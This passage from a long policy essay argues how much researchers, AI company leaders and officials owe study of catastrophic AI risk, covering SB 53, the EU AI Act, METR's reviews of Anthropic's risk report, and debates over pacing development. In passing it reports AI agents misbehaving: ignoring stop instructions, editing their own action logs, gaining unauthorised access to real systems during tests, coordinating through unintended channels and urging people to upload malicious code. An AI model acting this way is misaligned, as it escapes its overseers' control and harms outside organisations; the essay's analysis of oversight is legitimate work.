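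Bengio thinks part of the difficulty was emotional. Researchers want to believe their work does good and find it painful to consider that it might be destructive, so they take comfort in reassuring arguments. This seems plausible, but it doesn't help anyone judge who is right, because safety researchers also have careers and self-images, and theirs depend on the danger being real. Bengio admits that biases probably still affect his own thinking.

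He and Krueger also mention that AI researchers are used to settling questions with experiments. No safe experiment can show whether a system would kill everyone. Bengio compares this with a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution is appropriate for writing a paper, but a researcher deciding whether to look into a danger needs something closer to Szilard's.

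Both accounts come from people who ended up worried. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger now thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. A researcher who studied the arguments carefully and found them weak would probably describe the same colleagues as sensible people who had better things to do. The two accounts do support a modest point about timing. Bengio's original view depended on an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and anyone who sets the question aside for a similar reason should return to it when the estimate changes.

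### The case for leaving it to specialists

A researcher might reply that studying these arguments is the job of safety researchers. Nobody expects every chemist to be a toxicologist, and a field in which everyone studied the same danger would get little else done. Kitcher's argument about dividing scientific work suggests that this reply is largely right.

Douglas's argument limits how much the other researchers can leave to safety specialists, because specialists can examine only the dangers they hear about. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that makes agents far more persistent, and reports only that they complete more tasks. The specialists may not learn for months that these agents keep trying after a user tells them to stop. The researcher has to know enough to recognise that the specialists would want to hear about this, but doesn't need to know how to fix it.

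Another objection is that nearer harms have a stronger claim on researchers' time. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that attention to a rogue superintelligence could distract AI researchers and others from more pressing risks, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that a listener named Reisner had a similar complaint about a talk by Bengio. Reisner objected that Bengio had warned of AI deceiving people in the future without mentioning that fake videos already affect public debate, and had not properly addressed the harm chatbots do to some users' mental health.

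People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it might distract from present harms. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he answers that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet in case they distract from child labour. He adds that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones should be allies, because both want governments to protect the public.

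This is a good answer to a demand for silence, but it doesn't help one person much in deciding how to use her time. A researcher with ten spare hours can't spend all ten on each problem, even if a society can discuss both at once. If she is building software that screens job applicants, she should probably spend most of those hours checking whether it treats applicants fairly, because the harm is likely, she would be directly responsible and few others can prevent it. The objection is a much weaker reason to skip the hour it takes to learn the basic argument. It is also weaker for someone who builds autonomous agents, since loss of control may be one of the nearer harms of that work.

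### How the duty varies with position

Students have little influence and often can't choose their projects. But study is most likely to change a decision at this stage, because they haven't yet settled on a speciality or an employer. A doctoral student might switch fields after reading a book, while a professor with thirty years in computer vision is unlikely to. Students also have more time to read than they probably will later. ACM's code applies to them too, according to Communications of the ACM.

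Academics influence others by training students and reviewing colleagues' work, as well as through their own papers. Douglas counts both among the accepted duties of a scientist, and both call for some understanding of the arguments. A student who asks a supervisor whether to worry about AI risk will probably take the answer seriously. Reviewers have to judge what authors say about harm, and NeurIPS tells them to reward authors who are open about it. A reviewer who regards every mention of loss of control as science fiction will penalise that openness instead. Academics may also be in the best position to criticise the arguments, because their salaries don't come from AI companies and they can say unpopular things with relatively little risk.

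Safety researchers owe the most study, because so many others defer to them. They have to assess all four premises, including those outside their speciality, and take the critics seriously. Someone who entered the field because a friend was frightened, and has since read only people who agree, may know the literature well without having tested the case for catastrophic risk. Safety researchers also need to understand the systems they make claims about, so any who know less machine learning than their colleagues have to study that too.

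Employees of AI companies can know things that outsiders can't find in the literature, such as how fast the next model is improving, whether the safety team gets the access it needs and what agents do when a test goes wrong. Many of them have recently used that position to speak publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the startup Thinking Machines, as well as the head of Anthropic. The signatories warned that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development.

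Some of the personal comments give outsiders information they wouldn't otherwise have. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google, wrote that recent progress had come as a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But only 76 of the 1,171 signatories had added a comment, and whether someone signed doesn't by itself show whether they have studied the arguments. An employee might know the subject thoroughly but not sign because they think the US government is the wrong body to ask.

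Signing also doesn't complete an employee's duty. An engineer might notice that an agent has edited the log of its own actions, file this as a minor bug and fix it. Someone who knew the arguments about loss of control would see that the edit might be relevant to them, and would tell the people who study such behaviour. Inside knowledge is useful to others only if the employee who has it can recognise what is important in it.

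### A minimum for each position

The minimum study times below are rough judgements, and people who learn that their work bears directly on one of the premises owe more time. Anyone can meet these minimums without concluding that the danger is real.

- A student should spend two or three hours learning to state the four premises and the standard replies to common objections. Before choosing a thesis topic or a job that involves frontier models or autonomous agents, the student should also read one able defender of the argument and one able critic.
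- An academic should spend an afternoon reaching the same level, and then ask at the start of each new project whether it could make AI systems more capable of acting on their own or harder to correct. An academic who uses ICML's ready-made statement should first have checked that it is true of the paper. If a student or a journalist asks about catastrophic risk and the academic hasn't studied it, the honest answer is to say so and name someone who has.
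- A safety researcher should spend several weeks assessing every premise, and should be able to present the best criticisms in terms that the critics would accept. The researcher should write down what evidence would lower their estimate of the risk, and review the whole case at least once a year or after any major incident.
- A company employee who helps to build or test frontier models should spend a day or two on the arguments and on the company's own reports of how its systems have misbehaved. The employee should know which colleagues study loss of control, ask whether they have access to the systems they are meant to study, and tell them promptly about any behaviour that bears on it.

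## What the leaders of frontier AI companies owe

The leaders of a frontier AI company owe the arguments for catastrophic risk at least as much study as safety researchers do, and they also owe the public an account of what they concluded. An employee who thinks the company is taking too great a risk can warn a superior, speak publicly or leave, but the chief executive can change what the company does. The board and the few senior people who decide what to train and when to release it can also do so, to a lesser extent.

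### Where the duty comes from

The general duty to avoid careless harm is strongest for people who create a danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, worried that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He therefore can't claim that the danger never occurred to him. Whether he is reckless in Douglas's sense depends on whether his company's share of the risk is reasonable, and he can't judge that without studying the risk.

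Leaders can also change what their companies do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face incident. No journalist or voter could have done that, and a regulator would have needed legal authority and time.

They also have information that others lack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In August, staff assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider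 search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Nobody outside the company could have run these searches or known that the first one was incomplete.

Finally, leaders have asked for trust. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage risks as its models improve, and earlier versions committed it to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. The third version dropped that unilateral commitment. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. If so, those people were relying on a promise and not just a prediction, like an editor to whom Professor X had promised a report within a week.

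These grounds require leaders to answer the arguments, which is the highest grade of engagement, both in published reasons and in decisions. The public can't inspect the company's systems, so it needs reasons that outsiders can check. It also needs the company's decisions to follow from those reasons, because publishing them protects nobody if the company ignores them. The company may decide to release a model if the published evidence suggests that it couldn't escape human control.

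### Why relying on staff is not enough

A chief executive can reasonably let a security engineer judge whether an AI agent could get out of a test environment, because the engineer knows more and the four conditions for deference may all hold. But the executive can't hand over the whole question of catastrophic AI risk.

A chief executive and the company's staff may disagree about the risks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that the right choices can make them very small. Axios reported that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. An executive in this position has to know which premises explain the disagreement.

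Staff can estimate a risk, but they usually have no authority to decide how much of it the company may impose on other people. A head of security might report that six more weeks would make a model harder to steal, but someone else has to decide whether the added security is worth the delay. Staff also depend on their leaders for promotion and often own shares, so they have reasons to soften bad news.

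About a hundred hours of study in the first year seems a fair minimum for a chief executive, and perhaps twenty for an ordinary director. They should spend some of those hours hearing from critics outside the company, and some reading unsummarised reports of how its AI agents have misbehaved.

### What the law makes companies study and publish

AI companies used to decide for themselves how much to publish about catastrophic risk. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required some disclosure. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they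 must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe below human extinction. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control, so companies have to study at least part of the loss of control premise. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

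New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The EU's AI Act goes further in some respects. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, and assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always assess the risk of loss of control, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are also expected to assign board-level oversight of these risks. But companies send the detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

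| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

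A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to SB 53's heaviest duties. A more serious weakness than the small fine is that each company writes the framework it must follow, which gives it a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic used this latitude to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defends both this framework and the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that rigid rules age badly in this field, but the public can't learn much about what a company's leaders would do from a framework that commits the company to very little.

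### The directors' duty to keep watch

These laws apply to companies, but Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, also imposes a duty of oversight on directors personally. The duty is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company. The state's supreme court explained in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

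*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how a board can fail at the first step. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Food safety is among the most important concerns for an ice-cream company, but a shareholder's complaint described a board with no committee for it, no regular reports on it and no set time to discuss it. The court therefore let the suit proceed. In 2021 a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. A 2023 ruling extended the duty to executives.

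By this reasoning, the board of a frontier AI company should receive regular reports on how the company's agents misbehave and whether staff can stop them, and a board that never asked for them would look much like Blue Bell's board.

However, the duty protects outsiders only indirectly. Directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, who sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The families of people who died have to rely on other law. Plaintiffs must also show bad faith, which is hard, and courts rarely apply the duty to ordinary business risks. When Citigroup's shareholders sued over its mortgage losses, a Delaware court ruled in 2009 that failing to foresee them was not a breach. The claims that survive usually concern companies that broke the law. SB 53 may therefore strengthen the directors' duty, because a board that ignores a risk assessment required by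 the state disregards both a danger and a legal obligation.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, and lawsuits are little use against extinction because nobody would be left to bring them. The leaders' moral duty to study the risk therefore goes well beyond their legal one.

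### METR's test of a written answer

A published risk assessment can look thorough without being sound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an unusually good one to check because independent reviewers went through its argument. The report divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Its listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low".

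Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

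This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR (2026) had found a similar problem in the February report's section on AI systems automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

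Anthropic's written engagement was specific enough for critics to find its faults, which a vague assurance of safety would not have been. It was much weaker as a justification for continuing. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it may not stay low as the company improves them. On automated research, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

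Outside checks also have limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, since publishing such evidence might itself increase the risk. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, with little chance to check it.

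The August report also disclosed that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations. This concerns misuse, not misalignment, but it shows why a leader has to read the company's safety policy and also make sure someone asks whether its safeguards are switched on.

### "Others would build it anyway"

Many leaders who accept that AI could be catastrophic continue to build it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Someone who believes this needs a reason for continuing to work on the next model.

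Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest argument for a careful company to keep building powerful AI. He argues that enough actors can build it that one company's withdrawal would not prevent it and might help authoritarian states build it first. The danger also depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain the technology. A careful company can therefore reduce the total risk by publishing its safety methods and making good practice an advantage in hiring, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice.

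Bernard Williams questioned this kind of reasoning with the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and do more harm. Williams doubted that this settles the matter, because people are responsible for what they do in a way that they are not for what others would have done. Even if only consequences matter, an AI company's position differs somewhat from George's. If the company withdraws, no identical company has to take its place, and there may be one fewer competitor pushing the others to hurry.

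The argument therefore depends on whether a careful company's example reduces risk by more than its competition adds, which nobody has measured. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent without the company. If its example makes the others safer and cuts the risk by a tenth, the chance falls to 9 percent. But if its competition also leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this raises the risk by a fifth, the chance becomes 0.9 × 1.2 × 10, or 10.8 percent, which is higher than without the company even though everyone's practices improved. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company does more to improve other companies' practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing to both superintelligence and "the top" is a bad trade if the top is still far too unsafe. He adds that, by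 Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

Another reply is that every company can use the same excuse. Suppose three companies would each stop only if the other two did. Each can truthfully say that the others would carry on if it stopped alone, but all three could stop together. *Pacing the Frontier* makes a similar point about competitive pressure. So the excuse justifies refusing to stop alone much better than it justifies refusing to seek an agreement. Amodei does seek one, and proposes coordination first among companies in democracies and then with China.

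He and his critics differ most over China. He considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more bluntly that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to test that assumption. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland also argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement is probably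 necessary anyway.

This plan is better than it first appears because it allows for China's refusal. Its main weakness is that a pause would shrink the lead, and nobody knows how much would be left if negotiations failed. A single chief executive can't carry out the plan, but can say when they would stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he owes a more exact account of what evidence would convince him, especially now that the company's scaling policy no longer commits it to stopping on its own.

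### What the training delay bought

Amodei once thought slowing down made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from the weak models of 2023. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the second essay, excerpted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

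Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland and the researchers Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much time such measures would buy:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
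|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The first figure is small because only one training run starts late, and Anthropic can continue its other research and keep improving its methods during the six weeks. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and slows the use of AI to build better AI, though researchers can still use the previous model. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate and says the waiting-period estimates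 have wide ranges.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was suggesting 50 km/h, but the 14-day wait looked to him more like 85, and he thinks the car must stop. This is a strong criticism of the policy if the edge is close. Amodei has still engaged with the argument for catastrophic risk, since he has assessed it, answered it publicly and made decisions that follow from his answer. Two or three days is also the wrong measure of whether the training delay serves its stated purpose. To judge that, Anthropic would have to report in January how much its security and alignment had improved.

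### Leaders who dismiss the arguments

A leader may study the arguments and find them weak. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own AI company, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S.," but he has also answered the arguments. He objects to the capability premise because he thinks language models can't really reason or plan and don't understand the physical world. In a public exchange with Stuart Russell in 2019, he also argued that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards.

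The first objection doesn't cover all of LeCun's work, however, because he hopes to build more capable systems by another route. For those systems he relies on the second objection, so he would need to show that the safeguards work. It would help if he named a test that a system with built-in safeguards should pass and one without them should fail, and let outsiders run it.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, objects to the effects of the warnings. He said on a podcast in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling end-of-the-world stories about AI. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence against any of the four premises. He also can't easily appeal to doubts about AI's capabilities, since in September he spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios.

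Amodei can also be dismissive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. Some people no doubt think like this, but he still has to answer colleagues like Hubinger, who give high estimates of the risk in sober language.

Doubting every premise is not enough to justify a confident dismissal of the risk. Suppose a leader takes capability for granted, because the company is promising it to investors, and gives each of the other three premises only a 10 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The leader has to give a reason to be nearly certain that a particular premise is false, or explain why the benefits make a risk of that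 size acceptable to people who never agreed to it. Either explanation should cover the company's own incidents, because a general theory that agents will obey is less persuasive after some have disobeyed.

### Conflicts of interest in both directions

Huang also suggested that executives who ask governments for regulation have deeply conflicted motives. He may well be right, because a warning that AI could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful it is, and established companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay reads as a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. But companies also benefit from reassuring people. Reassurance keeps customers calm and legislators inactive, and Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down.

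A company can profit from telling different audiences different things. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states while its leaders were calling for restraint. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic includes a letter to Congress that blamed its models' break-ins on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

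Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answered Calvin with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying a model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. These choices are somewhat weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's readiness to lose his OpenAI shares. The race to the top is supposed to reward responsible companies with better recruits and more customers, so part of the cost may be an investment.

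It is more useful to compare what a leader tells the public, legislators and investors about the same risk than to judge the leader's motives. Outsiders can seldom establish motives, and motives can't settle whether a warning or a reassurance is true. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October makes the comparison easier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noticed that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. American securities law makes companies liable for material falsehoods and misleading omissions in such documents, so leaders have a strong reason to be careful in them. If an executive's essay describes a danger that the prospectus plays down, or the prospectus describes one that the executive dismisses in interviews, the executive owes an explanation of the difference.

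## What regulators and legislators owe

The company leaders who called for a slowdown in September 2026 said they couldn't manage it alone and asked governments to help. That left ministers and regulators to decide about a danger that most of the people they act for can't investigate. A nurse can't question the head of an AI company or test its next model, but her government can. Officials owe her a good investigation and an explanation of their reasons. She can't demand that they reach her conclusion, because other voters want a different one and the officials may learn something that the voters don't know.

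Courts have long had to judge whether officials inquired well without deciding whether their conclusions were right. Two cases, one British and one American, provide tests that also work for AI.

### The Tameside and State Farm tests

In 1976 voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that had promised to keep the area's grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The previous council had planned to abolish them that September. The education secretary could overrule a council if he was satisfied that it was acting unreasonably, and he ordered the new one to carry out the old plan. The dispute ended in the House of Lords, where he lost *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976).

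Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said a court should decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information", not substitute its own opinion for his. Teachers' unions had threatened not to help choose pupils for 240 grammar-school places, which might have made the council's plan unworkable. But nothing suggested that the minister had considered whether head teachers would keep refusing once he let the council go ahead. He failed the test even though nobody doubted his good faith.

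In the American case, the government ordered carmakers in 1977 to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Four years later, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration revoked the rule. By then, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could easily and permanently detach most of them, so the agency concluded that the rule might cost $1 billion and save few lives.

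The agency never explained why it didn't simply require airbags, though its reasoning otherwise looks sensible. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency normally acts arbitrarily if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". An agency must also connect the facts it found to the choice it made. The court sent the matter back to the agency for more thought rather than ordering it to require airbags.

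Both tests leave officials free to make choices that others think foolish. Bolinder (2026) writes that courts shouldn't block an action that seems unwise if the agency has explained it and tied it to the statute's purpose. Four of the judges in State Farm wrote that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing costs and benefits. A government may therefore accept more risk from AI than its predecessor did, in return for faster growth, and still pass both tests.

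The legal tests have a limited reach. Tameside applies to ministers and other public authorities in the UK when they use powers the law gives them, and State Farm applies to US federal agencies. Neither binds a legislature. British courts don't review Parliament's reasons for passing or rejecting a bill, and the US Supreme Court noted in State Farm that it presumes Congress's laws constitutional, a more generous presumption than agencies get. State Farm doesn't cover the president either, because the court held in 1992 that he is not an agency. Judges expect fuller reasons from an agency that revokes a rule than from one that never made a rule. A government that declines to regulate AI will therefore seldom have to defend its reasoning in court.

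The tests can apply more widely as moral standards. The nurse depends on officials' inquiries just as much when officials decide to do nothing, or when the decision belongs to a president or a parliament.

### Whom two governments consulted

The Trump administration rejected a slowdown, while the British government, under Andy Burnham, began to act on the warnings. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. By Sunday, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Trump had told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and came from "negative forces". Garekar reported that Trump called the idea a hoax on Monday, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference.

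Trump did hear from the other side. Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* mentions a private dinner with Amodei, who declined to discuss it. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei, Huang, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft came to lunch at the White House on 29 September. But the lunch took place two weeks after Trump had announced his view, and that same day he promised never to stifle the technology. A consultation can still change an official's mind after he has announced a view, but changing it is then embarrassing.

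Burnham consulted people before making his main announcement to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, two days earlier. He also had a briefing from the AI Security Institute, the government's research body on advanced AI. Consulting before announcing is the better order, but the list includes nobody who thinks the danger is overstated. Burnham could have learned a good deal from an hour with someone like Thorstad.

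### Which arguments officials answered

Trump's replies were mostly about motives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and took such a call as a sign of a hoax. That inference is odd, since Kokotajlo's willingness to lose money counted in his favour. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, more coherently suspected that the established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals, and that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may be right, but that wouldn't make the warning false. Trump's only response on whether people could lose control of AI was a prediction that robots "are not going to be taking over the world".

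The administration's argument about China is more serious. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. A person could accept all four premises of the case for catastrophic risk and still oppose a slowdown for this reason. But Amodei had asked for an agreement that would eventually include China, not for America to stop alone. Officials who reject a one-sided pause and say nothing about a negotiated one have made much the same mistake as the highway agency, which rejected detachable belts without considering airbags. Bessent, the treasury secretary, came closest to addressing a negotiated pause when he asserted that the Chinese wouldn't pause. China's foreign ministry gave him some support when it called the American debate fear-mongering, though a government's public scorn doesn't reliably show what it would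 accept in private talks.

Burnham's argument was mainly about capability and control. He warned that AI systems might soon build their successors with little or no human involvement, in ways people couldn't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He said less about why such systems would have goals that conflict with ours, the premise critics such as Thorstad find weakest.

### What evidence they sought

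Sacks replied to the company heads, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and told them to slow down if they were frightened. As a private investor he could reasonably leave it there, but a presidential adviser who hasn't seen the evidence has a reason to ask for it. In its public statements at the time, the administration mentioned no attempt to check Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet. It may have had classified assessments, which would count in its favour.

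The US government can act on evidence about a particular danger. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because there was no AI safety law to use. In the same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. A government that makes review optional has chosen to know less about new models, and it owes the public a reason for that choice too.

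The best piece of official British inquiry came before Amodei's essay. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament on 7 September what AI agents had done over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through unintended channels. Some had tried to get people to take real-world actions, such as uploading malicious code.

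Narayan also gave reasons for less alarm. All the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and some models believed they were in a simulation. He said that existing best practice, with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. But he also said that the organisations affected had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards. Both statements can be true only if the required standards fall short of best practice, and Narayan promised to consider strengthening them. When an official presents the evidence on both sides, other people can check whether the policy follows from it.

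### What reasons they gave

At the September lunch, Trump said that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of AI. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters. Details weren't available that day. If he thought the risk was a hoax, it is surprising that he agreed to outside reviews. Perhaps something he heard had persuaded him, or perhaps he saw no downside. Under State Farm, an agency that changes its policy has to explain why, and it would be reasonable to ask the same of him.

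Burnham's reasons are easier to examine because he published the briefing he received from the AI Security Institute's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham proposed an international agreement on four "guardrails": AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

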